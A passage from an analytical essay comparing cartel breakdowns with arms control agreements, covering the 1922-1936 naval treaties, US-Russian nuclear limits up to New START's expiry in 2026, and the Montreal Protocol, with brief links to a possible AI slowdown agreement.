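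This second bias can't explain why cartels that punished broke up sooner, since it would make those cartels look longer-lived. More likely, the cartels that punished were already in trouble. Trade associations may likewise have formed in industries where firms already cooperated well. The number of members may seem to have no effect because large groups attempt a cartel only when other conditions are unusually good. A large market share might indicate that the industry is hard for outsiders to enter, in which case recruiting more members would not make a cartel last longer. In arms control, simple bans may have lasted because states accept a total ban only on weapons they can spare.

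### Where cartels and treaties agree

In both cartels and arms control, parties need to see what the others are doing, but they don't always need inspectors. The 1922 naval treaty did not provide for verification, perhaps because governments assumed they could see large warships being built. Cartel members swapped sales figures but rarely told each other their costs, which a rival could have exploited. Coe and Vaynman found that states were similarly reluctant to reveal military secrets.

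The two literatures differ on whether the number of parties matters. Scharre and Lamberth think agreements are easier when fewer countries are needed, and they link the collapse of several treaties to the rise of new powers. The cartel studies find no consistent effect of the number of members. The two literatures disagree less than this suggests, because the new powers were often outside the treaties, and outsiders harmed cartels too. Arms control also has nothing comparable to a trade association that monitors dozens of competitors and mediates among them every week.

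A large gain from moving alone is the main obstacle in arms control. Its effect on cartels is harder to isolate. A big customer makes secret undercutting more profitable, and one study found that American export cartels with relatively large buyers dissolved sooner. But in the sample of 81, concentrated customers had no significant effect. Large buyers sometimes accepted a cartel if it gave them better terms than their smaller competitors got.

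The evidence on future dealings is more consistent. A cartel was more likely to collapse if one of its members earned too little to cover its interest payments, though falling prices in a failing cartel could also have caused the low earnings. Short-term market interest rates had no effect in that sample. But in *Price-Fixing Hits Home* (2015), Levenstein and Suslow analysed more than 500 American cartels prosecuted between 1961 and 2013 and found that breakups were more likely when real interest rates were high.

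War puts more strain on both kinds of agreement. When war stopped the German bromine cartel from exporting, the American company Dow saw that the Germans could no longer punish it and began selling in markets reserved for them. Early in the Second World War, according to Scharre and Lamberth, Hitler held back from bombing British cities because he feared that Britain would retaliate in kind. After German bombers hit central London by mistake, Britain bombed German cities in return.

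Scharre and Lamberth find that a treaty's legal status has little or no bearing on its success, which makes sense when there is no authority above the parties. Governments had much more influence over cartels. The Japanese export cartels, which had their government's active support, lasted longest on average. Most of the cartels convicted since 1990 ended when governments acted against them, and antitrust law could also obstruct an agreement among AI companies to slow down.

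## The naval treaties of 1922 to 1936

The naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s limited weapons that great powers valued highly and were already building, which few arms agreements have done. From 1922 they restricted the largest warships of five countries, and from 1930 they restricted nearly every kind of warship in three of them. No country could send inspectors into another's dockyards. The main limits expired at the end of 1936, after Japan gave two years' notice that it would leave.

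### The Washington bargain

Britain, the United States and Japan fought on the same side in the First World War and came out of it with the strongest navies. In 1916 the US Congress had authorised 156 warships, including ten battleships and six battle cruisers. Battle cruisers had guns like a battleship's but less armour, which made them faster. Navies called both types capital ships. In 1919 the American navy's senior board urged the government to complete this programme and even double it (Hall, 1982, *Britain, America and the Search for Comprehensive Naval Limitation 1927-1936*).

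*Five Arms Control Lessons for the 100th Anniversary* (Costlow, 2022) describes Japan's planned "eight-eight" fleet as eight battleships and eight armoured cruisers, all less than eight years old. By 1921, according to *The Washington Conference, 1921-22* (Goldstein and Maurer, 1994), Japan had launched the world's largest battleship, the United States had 13 capital ships under construction, and Britain had four. Ships were also getting bigger. A battleship of about 10,000 tons had been normal little more than a decade earlier, but the British battle cruiser *Hood*, completed in 1920, displaced 41,200 tons.

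Britain was short of money after the war, and even in 1913 it had produced only a quarter as much steel as the United States. President Warren Harding was ready to exploit this. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, he told his secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, that the Americans would begin politely, but if the other powers refused, the answer would be "God damn you, it's a race!" In prisoner's dilemma terms, he was reminding the others how low P would be for them.

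Hughes opened the Washington conference in November 1921 by offering to stop building capital ships and to scrap some if the other naval powers did the same. The offer was so popular that the admirals present could do little to resist it, according to the historian Ernest May's foreword to Goldstein and Maurer's book. Five countries signed a treaty in February 1922. Its text, in *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922), from Foreign Relations of the United States, contains these limits:

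| | Capital ships (tons) | Ratio | Aircraft carriers (tons) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 5 | 135,000 |
| British Empire | 525,000 | 5 | 135,000 |
| Japan | 315,000 | 3 | 81,000 |
| France | 175,000 | 1.67 | 60,000 |
| Italy | 175,000 | 1.67 | 60,000 |

Histories often give the French and Italian share as 1.75, but the tonnages work out at 1.67.

The treaty named the capital ships that each country could keep. The United States, Britain and Japan had to disable the rest within six months after the treaty took effect and finish scrapping them within eighteen. No country could start a new capital ship for ten years, apart from two for Britain and a few for France and Italy. New capital ships could not exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than 16 inches, which ended the competition in size as well as numbers.

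Many Japanese officers wanted 70% of the American tonnage instead of 60%. But according to the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*, Kato Tomosaburo, the navy minister who led the delegation, saw an advantage in mutual limits because they would also shrink the American fleet that threatened Japan.

A freeze on bases made the ratio easier for Japan to accept. The United States, Britain and Japan agreed not to build or enlarge fortifications or naval bases on most of their Pacific islands. The freeze covered the Philippines, Guam and Hong Kong, but not Hawaii. An American fleet sent to fight near Japan would therefore be thousands of miles from its nearest major dockyard, so Japan could hope to defend its home waters with a smaller force.

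At the conference, Britain and Japan also replaced their alliance with a looser agreement that included other powers, and a Nine-Power Treaty committed its members to respect China's independence.

The naval treaty had no penalty clause. It would last until the end of 1936 and continue after that unless one of the five countries gave two years' notice, and one country's withdrawal would end the treaty for all of them. This resembled permanent retaliation with a long warning, since a country that left could not keep the others bound.

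### Rivalry moves to cruisers

The Washington treaty limited each cruiser, destroyer or submarine to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns, but not how many a navy could have. At the end of the First World War, most cruisers displaced between 3,000 and 5,000 tons and carried 6-inch guns. Navies then built cruisers up to the new maximum, and sailors called the result the "Washington cruiser". Hall writes that designers wanted the most powerful ship that would not count as a capital ship, and the type proved of little use in the Second World War, which had few of the gun battles it was meant for.

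The treaty also let each country finish two of its condemned capital ships as aircraft carriers of up to 33,000 tons. In the 1970s, the political scientist Hedley Bull cited the naval treaties as a warning to American and Soviet negotiators. As May summarises him, limits on big-gun ships had stimulated work on alternatives, particularly carriers and submarines. But carrier tonnage was also limited, and better aircraft would have made carriers more important anyway. Cruisers are a clearer example of rivalry shifting to other kinds of ship, because the treaty limits directly shaped their design.

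Cruisers were also harder to limit. Two equal battle fleets can deter each other, so both countries may feel safe at parity. But cruisers also protected merchant shipping, and in the war it had taken many of them to hunt down a single raider. A country that depended on sea trade might therefore want several cruisers for each one its rival had. If both countries reason like this, no ratio will make both feel secure. Planners tried to calculate how many cruisers they needed from the length of trade routes and the number of bases, but Hall thinks the question had no definite answer.

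Britain wanted many small cruisers to guard a worldwide empire, while the United States, which had few overseas bases, wanted larger ships with a longer range. President Calvin Coolidge called a conference at Geneva in 1927 to extend the Washington limits, but France and Italy declined to attend, and the British and Americans failed to agree on cruisers in more than six weeks of talks. May thinks progress after Washington was slow partly because naval officers had more influence in the later negotiations.

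This was mainly a dispute over terms, the kind of obstacle Fearon expects when an agreement will shape the balance for years. Relations reached a low point afterwards, and by 1929 the two countries were close to a cruiser race.

### London, 1930

The two sides settled the dispute at London in 1930 by dividing cruisers into heavy ones, with guns larger than 6.1 inches, and light ones. The United States could have more heavy cruisers and Britain more light ones. The text in NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament* sets these limits in tons for the end of 1936. The last column and the totals follow from them:

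| | United States | British Commonwealth | Japan | Japan as a share of the US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy cruisers | 180,000 | 146,800 | 108,400 | 60% |
| Light cruisers | 143,500 | 192,200 | 100,450 | 70% |
| Destroyers | 150,000 | 150,000 | 105,500 | 70% |
| Submarines | 52,700 | 52,700 | 52,700 | 100% |
| Total | 526,200 | 541,700 | 367,050 | 70% |

Japan had demanded 70% in heavy cruisers as well, and the treaty narrowed the gap by delaying American construction. The United States could have 18 heavy cruisers but planned to complete only 15, totaling 150,000 tons, by 1935. It could not complete the other three before 1936, 1937 and 1938 respectively. Until 1936, therefore, Japan's 108,400 tons would amount to 72% of the American total. The United States got a formal ratio it could accept, while Japan had close to the ratio it had asked for during most of the treaty's term.

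Britain, the United States and Japan also agreed to take nine more capital ships out of service, and the pause in building new ones continued to the end of 1936, with exceptions for France and Italy. Those two countries signed other parts of the treaty but stayed out of the limits on cruisers, destroyers and submarines.

This was a particular problem for Britain, which had to consider the French and Italian fleets in Europe as well as the American and Japanese ones. The negotiators responded with what became known as the escalator clause. If one of the three decided that new warships built by an outside power threatened its security, it could raise its own limits after telling the other two how much it meant to add and why. The other two could then make proportionate increases in the same type of ship.

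The escalator clause let the parties respond to a threat without ending the whole agreement, whereas withdrawal from the Washington treaty would end it. But the clause could also spread a local rivalry around the world. If new Italian cruisers led Britain to build more, Japan and the United States could add cruisers in the Pacific, even though no one there had provoked them.

### Japan's notice

Japan's navy had been divided since Washington. The Navy Ministry generally favoured keeping to the limits, and its supporters became known as the treaty faction. The fleet faction, strongest in the Naval General Staff, wanted a larger navy. The Japan Society's review of a book by the historian Sadao Asada dates the open struggle between the ministry and the general staff from the 1923 death of Kato Tomosaburo, whom Asada considered the navy's last effective leader.

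The London conference turned Japan's dispute over naval ratios into a national crisis. In November 1929 the cabinet of Hamaguchi Osachi resolved to seek 70% of the American tonnage, both overall and in heavy cruisers, and 78,000 tons of submarines. It got the overall figure, but only 60% in heavy cruisers and a third less submarine tonnage than it wanted. The National Diet Library's *London Naval Conference* reports that Kato Hiroharu, chief of the Naval General Staff, tried to appeal to the emperor to block the treaty, and that the navy, joined by the opposition party and right-wing groups, accused the government of usurping the emperor's supreme command by overriding Kato.

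Hamaguchi won, and Japan ratified the treaty in October 1930. But his cabinet had promised the navy extra money to make up for the treaty's "defects". *Katō's final years* recounts that even Katō's successor was determined to get that money.

In 1931 Japanese forces seized Manchuria, in north-eastern China, which violated the Nine-Power Treaty but none of the naval limits. *Return to great power competition*, a study of the navy's public relations, finds that the navy lost control of the public debate over naval limits after the London conference and then the seizure of Manchuria.

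Japan gave notice on 29 December 1934. *The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State*, Saito's note to the American government, states that Japan wanted to end the ratio system and to abolish or strictly limit aggressive types of warship. Japan had asked the other powers to give notice jointly, and acted alone when they refused. *Japan to Act*, a newspaper article from that week held by Papers Past, reports that Saito offered to discard half of Japan's navy in return for a common upper limit for all three fleets.

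In *Press Release Issued by the Department of State, December 29, 1934*, Hull (1934), the American secretary of state, accepted that any nation could decline to renew a treaty. But he distinguished equality of armaments from equality of security. Countries had different defensive needs, so equal fleets would not make them equally safe. If Britain and the United States had to keep ships in other oceans while Japan could keep its whole fleet near home, equal totals would leave Japan by far the strongest power in the western Pacific.

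According to The Spectator's *The Naval Treaty Denounced* (1934), the notice made no material difference because Japan's departure had been so widely predicted. The five powers met again in London a year later, and Japan walked out in January 1936.

### What was left in 1936

The United States, Britain and France signed a replacement treaty in March 1936. It no longer limited how many ships each country could have, as the text in NavWeaps' *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament* shows. It kept the maximum of 35,000 tons for a capital ship and lowered the maximum gun size to 14 inches. The gun limit would return to 16 inches if any of the Washington powers had not agreed to the lower one by April 1937. Parties also had to announce each year's building plans and wait at least four months before laying down a ship.

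The treaty let parties set aside each of these promises in some circumstances. A party at war could suspend the treaty, and a party that felt threatened by an oversized ship built by a country outside the treaty could exceed the limits after three months of consultation. A party could also depart from its announced building plans in response to almost any other change that it thought affected its security, but not in response to another party's building within the limits.

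Britain then tried to bring in other naval powers, and each newcomer made the limits harder to maintain. Germany would not accept further restrictions unless the Soviet Union did. The Soviet Union refused limits on its Pacific fleet because of Japan and asked for nine or ten cruisers with larger guns than the treaty allowed. Britain feared that Germany, and then perhaps Japan, would want more cruisers too, and that France, Italy and the United States would react. The Soviet Union eventually settled for seven cruisers and Germany for five. Hall concludes that the agreements of these years had no effect on what the signatories did, and that limitation by agreement "first requires a desire for limitation."

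### Counting ships and weighing them

A capital ship was hard to hide because building one took years and a large dockyard. The Washington treaty let a country start building a replacement up to three years before the old ship was due to retire at age 20, which suggests that the negotiators expected construction to take about three years. A rival that discovered an illegal ship in its first year or two of construction could begin one of its own before the cheat had gained much, and detection took much less time than that.

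The parties also had to report when they laid down and completed their ships, along with each ship's length, width and depth in the water. These measurements allow a rough estimate of a ship's weight, and a foreign naval attaché could check some of them from the shore. But the limits applied to "standard displacement", the weight of a ship with its crew, ammunition and stores but without fuel or reserve water for its boilers. Nobody could determine this figure exactly by looking at a ship in harbour.

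There was some cheating on weight. Baird Maritime's *Book Review* of Robert Stern's *The Battleship Holiday* says that the British, Germans, French, Italians, Americans and Japanese all bent the rules to varying degrees. This is a trade publication's general verdict, but the treaty limits give some idea of how much overweight building could have mattered. At London, Japan's allowance for heavy cruisers was 17,600 tons short of 70% of the American one. To make up the difference secretly, Japan would have had to build its twelve heavy cruisers an average of 16% overweight. An excess of 5% on each would have gained it 5,420 tons in all, about half a cruiser.

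An extra thousand tons of armour might decide a fight between two ships, but to change the balance between whole fleets a country needed more ships, which other countries would have noticed. The treaties could therefore withstand cheating that was hard to detect, because its effects were limited. This fits Coe and Vaynman's finding that the most successful limits of the period covered ships that spies could count.

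Keeping the size of its ships secret became more valuable to Japan once it was free of the limits. In May 1936 rumours spread in Europe and the United States that Japan was designing a giant battleship. The Japanese government denied the rumours, but they were true, and the ships of the *Yamato* class displaced 66,000 tons. Designing a ship was not a breach, and the limits had expired by the time Japan laid down the *Yamato* in November 1937. According to Hall, Japan refused to join the 1936 treaty partly because it would have had to announce its own building plans, and it valued keeping them secret more than learning everyone else's.

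### Low temptation and a known ending

During the 1920s, governments had little to gain from cheating. They did not expect a major war soon, and a ship built early would be out of date when one came. Treasury officials also welcomed a reason to save money. T was therefore low, and navies could wait to build. In the 1930s, when war seemed possible, a warship already in service became much more valuable. The same agreement then had to withstand a stronger temptation to cheat, like the cartels that struggle in a boom.

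The prospect of another conference also encouraged restraint. The Washington treaty required one after eight years, and the London treaty required one in 1935. Britain and the United States saw little point in building up to limits that the next conference might lower. Britain cut its cruiser programme in 1927 and 1929, hoping that others would cut theirs.

After Japan gave notice, all the parties knew that the limits would end on 31 December 1936, but they largely kept to them until then. The simplest theory of repeated games predicts that they would have started breaking the rules at once. By Hall's account, Japan kept its fleet at treaty levels throughout the period, while Britain and the United States reached their limits for smaller ships only at the very end. Construction times help explain why the parties complied. A battleship begun illegally in 1935 would not have been ready before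 1938, and in the meantime it would have given richer rivals a reason to start building early.

Limiting the agreement to a few countries worked while there were few serious navies. Then Germany began to rearm, and in 1935 Britain agreed that the German fleet could grow to 35% of the size of Britain's (Naval Gazing, 2019). Each new navy could give one of the original parties a reason to want more ships. Hall thinks the system's breakdown showed how vulnerable such limits are when they leave out some countries and weapons.

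### Why Japan left

One explanation is that Japanese officers resented the ratio. In *The Revolt against the Washington Treaty*, Asada (1993) uses Japanese naval records to trace how opposition grew among officers after 1922, particularly on the Naval General Staff, up to the dispute over the 1930 London treaty. Japan's demand for equality in 1934 fits this account. But officers had resented the ratio since Japan signed, and Japan still kept to it for more than a decade. Resentment can explain what the navy wanted better than it can explain why the navy prevailed when it did.

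Domestic politics helps explain the timing. May notes that Asada, Thomas Buckley and Roger Dingman, who wrote the main histories of the 1960s and 1970s, all emphasised how far domestic politics shaped government policy. In Hall's account, liberal politicians dominated Japan in the 1920s and favoured civilian control of the armed forces and cooperation with the West. The depression reached Japan in 1929 and strengthened the extreme nationalists, who could use the London treaty against the government. In the struggle, the government lost control over the navy. Japan stopped wanting the agreement because different people had come to power, so a higher discount factor or better monitoring would not have helped.

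Other critics blame the Americans and British for building too little. Goldstein and Maurer argue that the arms control regime contributed to slow rearmament in the 1930s and so to the failure to restrain Japan. In 1930 Japan was the only power at or near its limit in every type of smaller warship, while the United States and Britain were well below theirs.

On its own, the American decision to leave part of its allowance unused should have made Japan keener to stay, because it gave Japan a better real share than the ratio promised. That changed when American rearmament began in 1933. If the United States built all the ships it was entitled to, Japan would lose this advantage without anyone breaking a rule. Japan gave notice of withdrawal the following year. The timing suggests that the end of American restraint may have mattered more than the restraint did, but it coincided with the political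 changes in Tokyo, so it is hard to separate the two.

The conflict over China was more fundamental than the number of ships. Goldman (1994), in *Sunken Treaties*, distinguishes arms control that is part of a wider political settlement from arms control that only sets technical limits. Washington was part of a wider settlement, because its ratio came with agreements about alliances, bases and China. Japan broke that settlement when it took Manchuria, and the remaining naval limits then restricted fleets that might soon have to fight over China. May adds that the international order of the 1920s depended on the American economy and collapsed when that economy failed.

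This explanation accounts for the most evidence. It explains why Japan wanted superiority near home, why Britain and the United States would not grant it, and why the negotiators could not reach a compromise on cruisers in 1935, although they had in 1930. Japan's internal struggle was part of the same process, since the nationalists who opposed the naval treaties also opposed cooperation with the Western powers.

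The lack of an enforcer is the hardest factor to assess. In 1940 Harold and Margaret Sprout argued in the first serious history of the conference that the negotiators had relied too much on hope. According to May, they concluded that agreements need precise terms and policing. During the early Cold War, sceptics cited the naval treaties as evidence that nuclear agreements would need tight enforcement.

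But Japan did not need to evade enforcement of the naval treaty, because it had a right to leave. According to an American telegram about Japan's notice, published by the State Department's Office of the Historian, Japan acted legally in ending the naval treaty but illegally in breaking the Nine-Power Treaty. Inspectors in Japanese dockyards would have changed little. Enforcement might have mattered a great deal if it could have reversed the occupation of Manchuria, but that would have required an authority strong enough to coerce a great power.

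### A decade of restraint

The claim that the treaties worked for about a decade and then ended when members openly withdrew is largely right for capital ships. The United States, Britain and Japan destroyed ships they would otherwise have kept, abandoned others during construction and, apart from Britain's two permitted ships, started no new ones until the limits expired. The number of ships already under construction in 1921 is the main evidence against Oye's Harmony, where nobody wanted the forbidden weapon anyway. Britain's money troubles and the reluctance of American voters might have slowed the race without a treaty, but neither government could easily have stopped while the other two continued. The naval historian John Jordan thinks the treaty was not disastrous for any of its members, according to StrategyPage's *Book Review* of his study.

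The record is weaker for smaller warships. For eight years the Washington treaty encouraged countries to build larger cruisers. The London limits were mostly higher than the number of ships Britain and the United States had, so they required few cuts, though Hall credits them with preventing the cruiser race that seemed about to start in 1929. The decade was not peaceful in other ways, since Japan broke the companion treaty on China five years before the naval limits ended.

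Japan's open withdrawal was still better for the other parties than secret cheating would have been. They had two years' warning, and any battleship Japan started after the limits expired would take about three more years to build, so in principle they had about five years to respond, from the end of 1934 to the end of 1939. Later nuclear weapons agreements and some proposals for AI also include notice periods, but these protect the other parties only if they can use the time to respond.

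Britain found this difficult because years of restraint had damaged its ability to build warships. Orders in the 1920s were too few to keep its naval shipyards busy, so some turned to merchant ships and others closed. The production of guns and armour suffered most, until one company, Vickers-Armstrong, supplied almost everything. In Gan's model of an AI pause, the response window shrinks because a potential cheat can advance faster as computing power accumulates. Britain's window shrank even without new technology on its rivals' side, because Britain itself now took longer to catch up.

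## Agreements that lasted longer: nuclear limits and the ozone treaty

The naval limits lasted fourteen years. The United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, limited their long-range nuclear forces for more than fifty years through a series of agreements from 1972 to February 2026. The Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty that phases out chemicals harmful to the ozone layer, is still in force. The nuclear agreements had two main parties and no enforcer, while the ozone treaty has 198 parties and restricts trade with any country that doesn't join.

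### Counting missiles from orbit

The two superpowers began negotiating once the Soviet Union had roughly caught up with the United States, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control* (2026). Their main agreements were these:

| Agreement | Main limits | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| SALT I, 1972 | Froze missile launchers at 1,710 American and 2,358 Soviet | Expired in 1977 |
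| ABM Treaty, 1972 | Two missile-defence sites each, with 100 interceptors apiece; one site from 1974 | United States withdrew in 2002 |
| SALT II, 1979 | 2,400 launchers and bombers each, due to fall to 2,250 | Never ratified; United States dropped it in 1986 |
| INF Treaty, 1987 | No ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | United States withdrew in 2019 |
| START I, 1991 | 6,000 warheads and 1,600 launchers each | Expired in 2009 |
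| Moscow Treaty (SORT), 2002 | 2,200 deployed warheads each | Replaced in 2011 |
| New START, 2010 | 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, 800 launchers each | Expired in 2026 |

The ABM Treaty limited missile defences because a country that could shoot down its rival's missiles might feel free to attack, and because the rival would build more missiles to get through.

The early agreements counted launchers, meaning silos and submarine tubes, because satellites could photograph them. Negotiators call satellites and other remote sensors "national technical means." In 1983, American satellites detected the best-known violation of the ABM Treaty, a large radar that the Soviet Union was building near Krasnoyarsk. The radar was still years from being operational. The Soviet government admitted the breach in 1989.

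Satellites can't show how many warheads a missile carries. SALT I did not limit warheads, and both countries fitted several to each missile, much as navies turned to big cruisers after 1922. In NPR's *For the first time in decades* (2026), Rose Gottemoeller, who later led the American New START negotiating team, recalls that at the peak each side was believed to have about 12,000 nuclear weapons pointed at the other.

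### Letting the inspectors in

The INF Treaty was the first of these agreements to let each side send inspectors to the other's bases. By 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles, each observing the other's work. Later treaties combined satellites with inspections and exchanges of data.

New START allowed each country 18 short-notice inspections a year. On ten of them, inspectors visited bases with deployed weapons and could choose one missile and count its warheads. Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* explains that the host could cover the warheads as long as inspectors could still count them. This addressed the problem Coe and Vaynman describe, because inspectors got the warhead count they needed and learned little about the weapon's design.

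Counting actual warheads also made the figures more accurate. START I had counted a fixed number of warheads for each type of missile, whether or not a missile carried that many. Under that rule, the United States declared more than 5,900 warheads in July 2009, while the Pentagon put the real number below 2,200, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START*.

Each missile also had a unique identifier, and Russia had to give 48 hours' notice before a new solid-fuelled missile left its factory at Votkinsk, so that satellites could follow it. The Federation of American Scientists' *A Decade After Signing, New START Treaty Is Working* reports that the two sides had carried out 328 inspections and exchanged 19,852 notifications by early 2020. That is about 36 inspections a year between them, nearly the maximum allowed. By the end of the treaty, they had exchanged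 more than 25,000 notifications.

### What a cheat could gain

A hundred secret warheads would have raised either country's deployed force by about 6%, and the other would still have had more than enough warheads to retaliate. The American government applied this reasoning in January 2023. It reported that Russia had probably been under the warhead limit at the end of 2022, and that any excess earlier that year was not militarily significant, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

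A large breakout was a more serious worry, because both countries kept thousands of warheads in storage. *United States nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) put the American stockpile at about 3,700 warheads, of which about 1,770 were deployed. (The deployed figure isn't directly comparable with the treaty limit, which counted each bomber as one warhead however many it could carry.) To reduce this risk, New START capped empty launchers as well as loaded ones and banned systems for reloading them quickly.

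Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* estimates how fast the United States could load its reserves:

- Bombers could take up to 800 weapons, hundreds of them within days or weeks.
- Submarines could realistically take another 400 to 500 warheads. This would need many months, since each submarine would have to return to port.
- Land-based missiles could go from 400 warheads to 800 at most, but refilling the 50 empty silos that this figure assumes would probably take several years.

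Russia faces similar constraints, and if both countries loaded as many warheads as they could, their deployed arsenals would nearly double. Satellites would probably detect much of the loading. Even if they missed some of it, neither country could be sure of destroying the other's submarines at sea, so each still had time to respond after the other had exceeded the limits.

### How the nuclear agreements came apart

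The United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002 because it wanted defences against smaller states such as North Korea. The Soviet Union had declared in 1991 that such a withdrawal would be grounds for leaving START I. Russia still stayed in START I and negotiated the Moscow Treaty, though it gave up on START II, which had never taken effect. Its slower reaction, which may have mattered more, was to develop a nuclear-powered cruise missile and an underwater drone. President Vladimir Putin has said these weapons are meant to counter American defences, and no treaty covered them.

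In 2019 the United States left the INF Treaty after accusing Russia for five years of testing a forbidden cruise missile. Russia denied the accusation. American officials also complained that China, which had never joined, was free to build missiles that the treaty barred the United States from building.

New START failed in stages. Both sides suspended inspections in 2020 because of Covid-19. In August 2022, six months after invading Ukraine, Russia barred American inspectors, and it then called off a November meeting of the commission that handled disputes. In February 2023 Putin suspended Russia's participation. The Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink* reports that he would return to the treaty only if the United States ended its support for Ukraine and if Britain and France joined arms control talks. Russia stopped sharing data, and the United States stopped too.

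Neither government abandoned the numerical limits during the suspension. The State Department (2025) told Congress that the United States could no longer certify Russia's compliance, but had found no large-scale activity above the limits. It judged that Russia might have exceeded the warhead limit by a small number during parts of 2024. American analysts reached these conclusions without inspections. This suggests that satellites were enough to rule out a major breach, at least for a few years after inspectors last checked the figures, but that small excesses had become harder to judge.

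In September 2025 Putin offered to keep New START's limits for a year after the treaty expired. President Donald Trump told a reporter that it sounded like a good idea but never formally replied, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. The two countries had already used its one permitted extension, so keeping the limits would have required a new promise.

### Since February 2026

On the eve of the expiry, Russia announced that neither side was bound any longer. A week later, Russian officials said their country would stay within the limits as long as the United States did. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) discusses a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the two governments talked. The two countries have shown such informal restraint before, largely observing SALT II for years although the US Senate never ratified it. But a handshake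 deal provides no inspections, and either side can drop it without notice.

The talks have produced little. On 1 October Putin said Russia was ready to return to negotiations, but on 20 October his deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said there was no bilateral dialogue, according to Ведомости's *Рябков* (2026). On 19 November Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes that their statement set out no steps towards limits. Коммерсантъ's *Рябков* (2026) reports that the next day Ryabkov said he saw no grounds for saying that formal talks would begin, with the United States alone or with China as well.

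Meanwhile, both governments could expand their arsenals. A 2025 American law provided $62 million to reopen submarine launch tubes that New START had closed and allowed work from March 2026. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute expects both countries to deploy more warheads in the coming years, according to Defence Industry Europe's *SIPRI says nuclear armed states are expanding and modernising arsenals* (2026).

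### The third country

The American government's main argument against another two-party treaty is that it would leave out China. Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026) reports that Thomas DiNanno, the official responsible for arms control, called a treaty with only one nuclear power "simply inappropriate in 2026". China has more than 600 warheads and may have over 1,000 by 2030. A limit that leaves the United States equal to Russia may look inadequate to American planners, who have to deter China as well. Britain had the same difficulty at the London naval talks of 1930.

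China has its own reason to refuse, since it would be accepting limits while the other two have several times as many weapons. Trump said in Shenzhen that the Chinese had offered to stop building if the United States gave up 2,000 warheads, which he said was hard for him to do. If his account is right, the dispute is at least partly about terms, and better monitoring would not settle it.

The breakdown with Russia had more to do with Ukraine. For decades Washington and Moscow had tried to keep nuclear talks separate from their other disputes, although the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan helped keep the Senate from approving SALT II. Russia now rejects that separation. China takes a similar position, and in 2024 it suspended nuclear talks with the United States over arms sales to Taiwan. By 2023 the relationship between Washington and Moscow had changed, as relations with Japan had after it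 seized Manchuria. Each side could still count the other's missiles by satellite, and an extra hundred warheads were no more useful than before.

### Were the nuclear limits easy to keep?

A sceptic could say that these agreements lasted because they required so little, since more warheads were of almost no use once each side could destroy the other several times over. Any list of successful treaties has this selection problem, because governments may mostly sign and keep the ones that require little of them. The timing supports the sceptic's view, as the deepest cuts came in and after 1991, when the Cold War was ending and both governments wanted to spend less.

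But the superpowers had acted as if extra weapons were useful. They added thousands of warheads in the 1970s and 1980s, when no treaty directly limited their number. The INF Treaty also eliminated American missiles that had reached Europe only four years earlier, after a bitter political fight. And the negotiators had helped keep the temptation low. The ABM Treaty kept each side's existing missiles useful as a deterrent, and the cap on empty launchers reduced what either side could gain by suddenly abandoning the limits.

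The objection still has force. SALT I is the clearest case of two determined rivals limiting weapons they were racing to build, but it left them free to race to add warheads instead. The record is better evidence that rivals can stop once they think they have enough than that they can stop while each still expects to win by going further.

### How the ozone treaty dealt with outsiders

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were cheap, stable chemicals used in refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam. They destroy the ozone in the upper atmosphere that shields people from ultraviolet light. Every country benefits from a healthier ozone layer whether or not it gives up CFCs, so each has a reason to leave that to others.

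The Montreal Protocol first required richer countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the 1990s. Members then tightened the schedule twice, ending production in those countries by 1996, apart from a few exempted uses. Developing countries had until 2010.

From 1990, members could not import CFCs from countries outside the treaty, and from 1993 they could not export CFCs to them. They also stopped buying refrigerators, car air conditioners and other goods that contained CFCs from non-members. The more of its customers joined, the more sales a country that exported refrigerators would lose by staying out. The treaty could therefore take effect only once countries representing two thirds of the world's CFC consumption had ratified it.

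These trade rules let members punish a defector without going back to making CFCs, which avoids the difficulty behind Barrett's limit on treaty size. A trade ban also hurts the outsider much more than it hurts the members, some of whose manufacturers gain from losing a competitor. The ban makes joining the better choice once enough others have joined, like staying at one's post in a stag hunt.

A trade ban might not have persuaded China and India to join, since they had large home markets and expected millions of families to buy their first refrigerator. In 1990 the members agreed to create a Multilateral Fund to pay the extra costs of switching for developing countries. The first three-year budget was $160 million, rising to $240 million if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, and the fund has since received more than $4 billion.

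Members that fell behind usually got help before punishment. Russia announced in 1995 that it could not meet its deadline. The other members restricted its exports, and donors helped pay to close its CFC factories, which stopped production at the end of 2000. Like the vitamin cartel's compensation scheme, this approach let members deal with a breach without the agreement collapsing.

### The missing CFC-11

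By 2010 the treaty had banned nearly all new production of CFC-11, a gas used to make foam. Scientists expected its concentration in the air to keep falling steadily, even though old foam and refrigerators would go on leaking it. Stephen Montzka and colleagues (2018) reported in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* that the fall had slowed by about half after 2012. Their measurements came from remote stations around the world. The difference in concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres had also grown, which pointed to a new source in the north. They estimated that annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes (give or take 5,000), or 25%. Changes in the circulation of the upper atmosphere could have accounted for up to half of that rise.

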